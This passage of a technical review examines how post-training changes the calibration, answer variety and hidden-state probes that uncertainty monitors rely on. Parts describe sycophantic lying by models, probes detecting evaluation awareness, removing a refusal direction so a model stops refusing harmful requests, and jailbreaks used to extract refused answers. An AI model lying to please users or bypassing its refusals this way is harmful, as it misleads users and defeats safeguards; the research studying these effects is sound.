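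In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the model from putting all its probability on one response. In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues start from, the optimal model's probability for each response is the original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is one, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is higher by 1 for the first, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the update raises the odds of the first answer from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2}$, or about 11. The probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. The first answer is still right on only 60% of such questions, so the model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. Its entropy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.29. A monitor that flags entropy above 0.5 would have flagged all these questions before the update and none afterwards, although 40%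 of the answers are still wrong.

The preference behind this change is moderate. Under the standard model of human comparisons, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time.

The formula has the same form as the adjustments in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, with $r/\beta$ in place of $\tau$. In preference training, the factor depends on how much the answer is liked rather than how often it is right, as in next-token training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two earlier accounts of how preference training goes wrong. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues describe a "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and leaves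 too little for alternatives that may be right.

DPO targets the same optimum, but its training data can push the model past it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO fits the probability that one response beats another and does not directly constrain the probability of either response. If each pair in the data has only one preference label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens, so it has no minimum.

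Some rewards change the probabilities of different wordings without changing the probabilities of different meanings. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" with probability 0.3 each, and "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" with probability 0.2 each. A reward of 1 for full sentences, again with $\beta$ at 0.5, raises "It's Canberra" to 0.53 and "It's Sydney" to 0.35. Canberra still has a total probability of 0.6, so the semantic entropy stays at 0.67, but the entropy over the four wordings falls from 1.37 to 1.04. A monitor based on token or sequence probabilities would register higher confidence, even though the model is no more likely to give the correct answer. Semantic entropy avoids this problem, but it is still affected by the loss of variety among samples that tuning can also cause.

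A reward can also make a model underconfident. If the reward always favours the correct answer by 1 in the earlier example, with answers at 0.6 and 0.4, the model's top answer is always right. But its confidence is only 0.92 when the correct answer started at 0.6, and 0.83 when it started at 0.4. Real rewards track correctness imperfectly and real training rarely reaches the optimum, so the owner of a monitor has to measure the size of the change rather than calculate it from the formula.

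### Why calibration can fail while the ranking survives

The simplest model of overconfidence is an update that multiplies every logit by the same number $k > 1$. If two options have logits that differ by $d$, the probability of the top one becomes $1/(1+e^{-kd})$. Every confidence rises, but the questions stay in the same order because a larger $d$ still gives a higher confidence. The AUROC therefore does not change, and the monitor needs only a new threshold.

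With three or more options, the order can change. The table shows two questions before and after an update that multiplies the logits by 3.

| Logits before the update | Top probability before | Top probability after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −10 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The model is more confident on the first question by either measure before the update, but more confident on the second afterwards. This happens because stretching the logits suppresses weak rivals faster than close ones, and the top answer to the first question has one close rival, while the top answer to the second has two weaker ones. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all the logits by one number, can reorder questions in the same way.

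Preference training adds a reward term that differs from question to question, rather than scaling all logits equally, so it can change which question the model is more confident about, even when each question has only two options. If a model has confidences of 0.6 and 0.8 on two questions, and training adds the reward gap from the earlier example to the first question only, the confidences become 0.92 and 0.80. An owner therefore has to measure AUROC as well as ECE after a round of preference training.

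### Measurements before and after post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI used the model's log-probabilities for options A to D as its confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and plotted that confidence against accuracy. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The base model and the RLHF model were equally accurate on average across the report's multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of accuracy probably does not explain the worse calibration.

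Developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the documentation of nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers have measured the calibration of some released models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21% for GPT-4o and 25% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO, tested on medical exam questions.

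Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the public base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU. They ran each instruct model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once with its chat template. This separates the effect of training from the effect of the chat format.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct, plain prompt | ECE, instruct, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct, chat template |
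|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% | 74% |

ECE rose in all six pairs, although accuracy rose too. Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and to 0.220 with the chat template, so training accounts for most of the increase and the template for the rest. ECE roughly doubled for Llama 3.1 70B but rose almost sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B. These figures count the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE that covers only the top answer.

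The instruct models were also worse calibrated than the base models when asked how sure they were. The P(True) method asks a model whether a proposed answer is correct and measures the probability it assigns to "true". Average ECE with this method rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.29 for the instruct models with their chat templates. When the models stated a percentage instead, average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61.

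### Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

The same researchers suspected that part of this overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed each instruct model a question and one of its four options, and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The options were the same in both versions, so any difference in confidence must come from whose turn they appeared in.

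All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Calibration was also worse, with ECE higher by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The increase in ECE varied by model. With P(True), it was 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B but only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B, which was not statistically significant.

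This suggests that a monitor that asks the model to check its own answer could easily be improved by presenting the answer as the user's. It also means that changing the monitor's prompt or the chat template can shift the scores even if the weights stay the same.

### An attempt to induce overconfidence with a sycophantic reward

If reward training raises confidence by favouring agreeable answers, rewarding a model for agreeing with mistakes should clearly damage its calibration. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. One version of the model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost a point for contradicting it, and gained up to half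 a point more for words that express certainty. A control version was trained with SFT on 3,000 correct trivia answers.

On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The increase of 0.006 over the original was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse described in the paper's title. It also did not show that such a reward is harmless, because training lasted only 750 steps and the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate effect. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, which suggests that the "base" model had already been instruction-tuned. If so, much of the usual damage to calibration may have occurred before the experiment began.

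### When further training helped

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of training methods. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further with SFT, GRPO or DPO on the same data for 1,600 steps. For four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For three free-text tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

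| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

No method raised the average ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller improvements after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence even if confidence stays too high. Higher accuracy cannot easily explain all of the change after DPO, because ECE fell by 4.6 points while accuracy rose by only 3.1.

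DPO can also improve calibration while worsening ranking. On GSM8K, its ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.047, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.773 to 0.629. An owner who checked only ECE would have approved an update that made the monitor much worse at picking out wrong answers.

The SFT result is impressive, but the setting favoured it. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included the yes-or-no questions about whether an answer was correct. SFT therefore trained the probabilities that the test measured, which ordinary instruction tuning does not do.

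Better calibration also made the threshold more useful for controlling how often a monitor raises an alarm. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change raised it from 2% to 84%.

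SFT on a single task can also improve ranking. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For average token probability, one pass through the training data raised the ratio from 0.06 to 0.36 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 0.09 to 0.35 on English-to-Afrikaans translation. On GSM8K, the ratio stayed close to zero. The benefit also depended on the monitor. For another score in the study, the ratio on SQuAD fell from 0.09 to −0.24 after the full training, which is worse than chance.

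SFT can also harm calibration when the test questions differ from the training examples. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning with SFT alone can significantly degrade calibration on multilingual tests. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for each example token slightly below 100%, reduced the calibration error for every combination of model and data, with little loss of accuracy. This result fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which gives reason to expect calibration only on the kind of data that the model learned from. SFT is thus safer for a probability monitor than preference training, but mainly on questions like those in the tuning data.

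### The search for a cause inside the model

If overconfidence had a known location in the network, a model's owner could inspect that location after each update. Entropy neurons were a promising candidate for it. These units in the last feed-forward layer have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token ranks highest. They act through the normalisation step before the output head, where they can scale all the logits together. A change in these neurons could make a model more confident without changing its answers.

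In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in the Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and chose the ten of these with the most even effect across the vocabulary. They compared each base model with its instruct version and, for two of the families, with an SFT version. Eight to ten of the ten neurons were the same in each of the five comparisons. The shared neurons also barely changed, with the measure that combines their weight size and effect on the logits generally moving by less than 1% of its average value.

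Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. Their evidence is strong against the idea that post-training rewires these neurons or recruits new ones. It is weaker against the possibility that earlier layers drive the same neurons harder after post-training, because the study compared weights and did not measure how strongly the neurons fire. Testing this would require recording the neurons' activations on the same prompts in both models, then swapping those activations between the models to see whether confidence changes with them.

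## What tuning does to the variety of sampled answers

Semantic entropy can flag an error only if the model's sampled answers to the question differ in meaning. Instruction tuning and preference training often make sampled answers less varied. The effect on a monitor depends on whether the answers vary less in wording or in meaning.

### Why the monitor needs disagreement

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and the answers form groups of six, three and one by meaning. The semantic entropy is

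$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten meanings give the maximum, 2.30, and ten with one meaning give zero, right or wrong.

Errors that the model repeats every time therefore limit the monitor. Let $c$ be the share of wrong answers with zero entropy, and $d$ the share of correct answers with zero entropy. Even if every other wrong answer scored higher than every correct one, the AUROC could not exceed

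$$1 - c + \frac{cd}{2}$$

because the repeated errors tie with some correct answers and rank below the rest. With $d$ at 0.8, an increase in $c$ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers this limit from 0.94 to 0.76. No threshold above zero catches any of the repeated errors.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same weakness, because its training labels come from the samples. If the model repeats a wrong answer, the label is "low entropy", which trains the probe to treat that question as safe. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) quotes Schuster and colleagues, who found this problem in a similar single-pass predictor.

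Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much self-consistent errors weaken error detection on four models and two question sets. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary and so look more doubtful than the repeated errors. Sequence probability also did badly on self-consistent errors, at 0.46 to 0.63. The AUROC of probes on hidden states, trained and tested on the same question set, fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.86.

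Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A more capable model can therefore make fewer mistakes while a sampling monitor misses a larger share of them.

### How much variety tuning removes

Liu's main experiment, published in March 2026, tested how often an instruct model gives only one answer. The model answered each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times, with a limit of 40 tokens per answer. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Sampling methods have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those questions because they give every question the same score. Token entropy was better than chance but still weak, at 0.603.

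The 40% figure depends heavily on how the study grouped the answers. Its main method merges two answers if they share at least 40% of the adjacent letter pairs that occur in either. By this measure, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" count as one answer because they share about 70%. A second method, which compares embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), put all ten answers in one group on 79% of questions. On a 200-question subset, the letter-pair method did so for 28.5% of questions, while the standard method for semantic entropy, which checks whether two answers imply each other, did so for only 6% to 9%.

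The standard check probably finds too many groups, because two long answers can make the same main claim with different details and so not imply each other. The true rate of repetition is therefore uncertain. Repetition also cannot fully explain why semantic entropy failed in this test. With the standard check, the model's answers fell into about five groups per question, but the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.51, so the variation did not track the errors.

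Part of the reason may be TruthfulQA itself, which tests misconceptions that a model can learn in pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA for every version of Olmo 3 it tested, including the base model.

On 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the single-group share from 32% to 8%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 cut it only from 62% to 38%, so more random sampling did not fully restore the missing variety.

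### Which training stage is responsible

For the base version of Qwen3-14B, all sampled answers fell into a single group on 1% of 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the instruct version. The rate was much lower in other instruct models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1% for Mistral 7B. Liu also used the letter-pair method to follow two model families stage by stage, one from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr and the other from Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3.

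| Model | Questions with one group | Mean groups per 10 answers | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 0% | 9.28 | 2.17 | 1.175 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.02 | 1.055 |
| After SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.90 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0% | 9.46 | 2.21 | – |
| After SFT | 0% | 9.02 | 2.12 | – |
| After SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.17 | – |

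Liu concludes that DPO collapses the variety of answers while token entropy keeps 66% of its base value. The Zephyr figures do not support that contrast, because semantic entropy kept 87% of its base value. The comparison is rough, since ten samples cap semantic entropy at 2.30 and the base model was already close to that cap. But token entropy clearly fell too, so a threshold on token entropy would also need checking. In the Tulu 3 family, variety hardly changed overall and rose slightly after SFT, so preference training does not always make answers uniform.

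SFT can also cause most of the loss of variety if its examples are narrow. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers. On TruthfulQA, the distance was 0.353 for the Olmo 3 base model. In the reasoning line, whose SFT examples came from two teacher models, SFT alone cut it to 0.119. The ordinary chat line started from that model, and SFT on more varied data raised the distance to 0.327. DPO then cut it to 0.158, and the final reinforcement learning stage cut it to 0.115.

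In these models, the answers became more similar in meaning while their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so. This is the pattern that harms a sampling monitor. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in OLMo 2, an earlier model, fell at every stage from base to SFT, DPO and RLVR, and that both lexical and semantic measures showed the loss. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in the content of generated stories, generally greater in larger models.

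Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the fall in Olmo 3's variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. Variety among correct answers does not help a monitor, and it causes false alarms if the grouping method counts it as disagreement.

### When tuning made errors easier to detect

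Hu, Zhang and colleagues (*Small Updates, Big Doubts*, 2026) found nearly the opposite. They further trained three instruct models on short answers from one of three question sets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (search queries) or SQuAD. They used three kinds of low-rank adapter, including LoRA. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, but some monitors improved much more. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, averaged over the three adapters.

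| Model | Question set | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQ-Open | +4.6 | +6.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | +4.9 | +6.5 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SQuAD | +5.9 | +1.3 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQ-Open | +0.9 | +6.9 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | +3.8 | +8.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SQuAD | +10.4 | +8.5 | +8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | NQ-Open | +6.5 | +10.7 | +3.4 |
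| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | +9.6 | +11.2 | +3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | SQuAD | +7.2 | +2.8 | +6.9 |

SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many samples support the main answer, had the largest average gain, at 14.2 points. Full SFT, which changes all the weights, had similar effects, improving semantic entropy in all nine cases, by 5.4 to 14.2 points, but worsening token entropy in three. Linear probes on the adapted models' hidden states gave mixed results.

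The researchers' explanation is that training made the format of the answers more uniform. To test this, they put examples of short answers in the original Llama model's prompt without changing its weights. They measured format variety by the standard deviation of answer length in tokens.

| Question set | Length spread: original | With examples | With LoRA | Semantic entropy AUROC: original | With examples | With LoRA |
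|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 5.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 0.701 | 0.675 | 0.741 |
| TriviaQA | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.815 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| SQuAD | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.805 |

The examples shortened the average answer on all three sets, but they made lengths more uniform only on SQuAD, where the model can copy the answer from a passage. Semantic entropy also improved only on SQuAD, so shorter answers alone are not enough to improve it.

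This fits the explanation but does not prove it. On NQ-Open and TriviaQA, the prompt failed to make the format uniform, so the test cannot show what a uniform format would have done there without changing the weights. On SQuAD, the prompt produced more uniform lengths than LoRA did but a smaller gain, so something else probably contributed to LoRA's gain. The length figures also cover the whole test set, so they mix differences between questions with differences among answers to the same question.

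### Why both results can be true

The studies tested different kinds of tuning. Liu compared base models with instruct models and found that variety fell most where training included preference data or an undisclosed recipe. Hu and colleagues started from instruct models, which had already had that training, and then used SFT on questions like those in the test. Liu's stage comparisons also counted groups of answers but did not test whether the base model's extra variety helped to detect errors.

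Losing variety can help or harm. Suppose a model knows the answer to one question but explains it in several ways, and the grouping method wrongly splits its ten answers into groups of four, three and three. On a second question the model is guessing, and its answers form groups of six, three and one, as in the earlier example.

| What the update did | Entropy, known answer | Entropy, guess | Result |
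|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.09 | 0.90 | The known answer looks more doubtful |
| Made the wording uniform | 0 | 0.90 | The guess looks more doubtful |
| Made the meaning uniform too | 0 | 0 | The monitor cannot separate them |

An uncertainty monitor that compares sampled answers needs to detect differences in meaning, and differences in wording alone are noise. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) offers some evidence that instruct models are less likely to vary their wording without changing the meaning. The study compared base and instruct versions of three models on four tasks, with 100 answers to each prompt. Entropy per token fell after tuning, but it became a much better guide to differences in meaning. After controlling for answer length, the study found that an increase of one standard deviation in entropy per token raised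 the log-odds of its measure of semantic variety by 0.69 in base models and 2.01 in instruct models. It did not test whether the remaining variety indicated errors.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that uncertainty methods had better AUROC overall on instruct models than on their base versions when answers were short. Moving from a base model to an instruct model therefore does not always worsen a sampling monitor's performance.

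### How to tell which case applies

Liu suggests sampling ten answers per question and distrusting sampling methods if all ten fall into a single group on more than 5% of questions. This test needs no correctness labels, but a model can fail it by consistently answering correctly. For example, a model that repeats its answer on the 80% of questions it gets right and varies its answers on the rest would fail, even though semantic entropy would detect its errors perfectly.

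A better measure is $c$, the share of wrong answers that the model repeats every time. The owner can sample both versions on the same graded questions and compare three things:

- **Repeated errors.** If $c$ rises, more errors are out of the monitor's reach.
- **Entropy on correct answers.** If it falls while $c$ stays the same, the update has probably removed noise. Fewer distinct wordings per question would support that reading.
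- **AUROC on all the new answers.** This gives the net effect, since an update can remove both noise and signal.

The grouping method must stay fixed, like the decoding settings, and the owner should read a sample of the groups to check that they put answers together by meaning. The margin of error on $c$ depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the number of questions. If $c$ is 0.4, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 wrong answers and about 7 with 200.

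A rise in $c$ can also come from better accuracy. Suppose the old model made 100 errors and repeated 20 of them every time. If the new model fixes 50 of the varying errors and changes nothing else, $c$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the remaining wrong answers vary as much as before and the monitor misses the same 20 errors. To find out whether the update itself removed variety, the owner can compare semantic entropy on the questions that both versions get wrong.

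## Whether hidden-state directions survive instruction tuning

A probe reads hidden states, so it can keep working when tuning makes a model's answers more uniform or its token probabilities more extreme. It fails if the direction it reads moves or disappears. Researchers comparing base and instruct models have mostly used probes for whether a statement is true, and found that truth directions change little. Directions for behaviour that post-training teaches, such as refusing harmful requests, change much more. Evidence on probes that predict whether the model's own answer is wrong is more limited, and it is mixed.

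### How to compute and compare truth directions

Researchers give a model true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in China", and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer for the last token of each. The truth direction is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones:

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

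The dot product $h \cdot t$ then scores a new statement, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be true. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 3) for true statements and (0, 2) for false ones. The direction $t$ is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages scores 4.5, which is a natural cut-off. A new statement with state (2, 2) scores 6, so the probe classifies it as true.

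To test whether a direction transfers, researchers compute one from the base model and another from the instruct model, then use each to classify the instruct model's hidden states for the same statements. The base model's direction acts as a frozen probe, and the instruct model's as a refitted one. The labels, like those for Duan's harmful prompts, do not depend on the model.

### Truth directions in Llama and Mistral

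Du and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with six sets of short statements. They trained each probe on five sets and tested it on the sixth, so the test topic was always new. For Llama, they used layer 12 of 32. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test statements | Number | Base probe on base model | Refitted probe on instruct model | Frozen base probe on instruct model | Frozen minus refitted |
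|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 1,496 | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 | +1.26 |
| Spanish words | 354 | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 | +3.76 |
| Inventors' countries | 406 | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 | +3.45 |
| Animal classes | 164 | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 | −2.29 |
| Chemical symbols | 186 | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 | −1.05 |
| Scientific facts | 561 | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 | −1.61 |

The frozen probe did better than the refitted one on three sets and worse on three, and averaged 0.6 points higher. Its largest deficit, on animals, amounts to about four statements. The frozen probe can do better because the refitted probe was also trained on other topics, so the refitted probe's score is not an upper limit. On cities, the same base direction worked much better on the instruct model than on the base model, so tuning seems to have made true and false statements easier to separate along that direction.

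The differences were also small for an SFT-only version of Llama (−0.37 to +2.15 points) and for Mistral's instruct model (−0.16 to +4.72 points). Du and colleagues excluded an SFT-only Mistral model because its probes did no better than guessing. They report accuracy rather than false-alarm rates, so anyone who reuses a probe still has to check its threshold.

A probe could detect a by-product of truth that doesn't affect the model's answers. To rule this out, Du and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model judged statements as TRUE or FALSE. They measured how far this moved the gap between the two answers' probabilities, as a share of the largest possible move. For example, raising the gap for false statements from −0.80 to 0.82 would cover 1.62 of a possible 1.80 and score 0.90. On Llama's instruct model, the base model's direction scored between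 0.66 and 0.90, and the instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The two scores never differed by more than 0.04 on any set, so the base model's direction still influences the instruct model's answers.

In another experiment, they copied hidden states for individual facts from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the instruct model, but states from the instruct model often failed in the base model. Tuning had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones, which a probe trained on the base model may not be able to read.

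### Refusal directions

Du and colleagues used the same subtraction to find a refusal direction, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in place of true and false statements. Removing this direction from a model's hidden states should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. They tested directions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the instruct model, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

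| Direction applied to the instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect. Similarly, removing Gemma 2 9B's own direction ended all refusals of harmful requests, but removing the base direction left 87%. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to instruct models.

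The evidence is not entirely uniform. On the small Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% from removing the model's own direction. The two Llama versions were also compared using different token positions and chat templates. Du and colleagues chose the best token position for each version, which was the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the instruct model. Some of the apparent change in direction may therefore come from reading a different token.

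This matters for uncertainty monitors because instruct models also learn to decline questions they cannot answer. A probe trained on the base model has been trained on few or no such refusals, and the truth results provide no evidence that it would score them sensibly.

### Answers that the instruct model declines to give

A model's hidden states can still encode information that the model has stopped stating. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked base models for numbers that instruct models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They trained linear probes to predict the base model's number from its hidden state after the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. They then applied the probes unchanged to the instruct versions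 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B. For comparison, they extracted the instruct models' own numbers with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals.

For many attributes, the frozen probes correlated with the instruct model's numbers about as well as probes trained on that model. Probes for other attributes transferred much worse, especially on political figures and invented names. In many of these cases, the probes trained on the instruct model also did badly.

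The labels here are the numbers each model outputs, right or wrong. They can change with the model, which makes the test more like updating an uncertainty monitor in that respect. If the instruct model would output a different number from the base model, the frozen probe scores badly even if its direction has not moved. The test is also more lenient than real monitoring, because a correlation, like AUROC, is unaffected by a shift in the scores.

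### Errors that follow the user's opinion

A truth direction can survive tuning but stop detecting a kind of falsehood it used to detect. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied sycophantic lying, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions with no other context, then repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert user who had already stated an answer. They labelled the response a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the matching control, the model kept its original answer even though the user had stated a different one.

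Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and facts about fiction, detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the instruct versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

Ying and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so refitting on ordinary facts would not solve the problem. But the information was still present. In the 70B instruct model, probes trained on sycophantic lies detected other sycophantic lies with an AUROC above 0.95, and a single probe trained on every kind of falsehood did well on all of them. An owner whose users often state their own opinions should therefore include such conversations in both the training and test data for a refitted probe.

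As Kazei's results showed, the angle between two directions can mislead, and this study offers a better measure. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a probe's weights on directions that barely vary have little effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

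$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

If a hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) both depend mostly on the first number and rank inputs in almost the same order. The cosine adjusted for the variances is 0.92, which reflects this agreement, whereas the ordinary cosine of −0.6 suggests that the probes nearly oppose each other.

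Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. These comparisons were all within one model, but the measure is the correlation between two probes' scores, so an owner can also calculate it for a frozen and a refitted probe on the new model's activations.

### How much of the hidden state changes

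*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes from each training stage of two Olmo models. The probes detect whether the model is being tested. The base direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later directions in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. In the worked example with equal noise in all directions, rotations of that size would lower a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.85 for the 7B angle and 0.88 for the 32B angle. Nearly all of the change came with SFT, since the directions after SFT, after DPO and in the final reasoning model were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998.

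Sparse autoencoders give a broader view. These small networks rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. If a dictionary learned from the base model also rebuilds the instruct model's states, the two models share most of their features. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that research in 2024 found that such dictionaries transfer well and attributed this to similar activations. The paper tests this explanation on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using dictionaries of 65,536 features with 100 active at a time.

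Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased the base autoencoder's unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base to the instruct model added only 2% to 3%. The kind of text therefore mattered more than the change in weights, which is another reason to keep the test prompts fixed.

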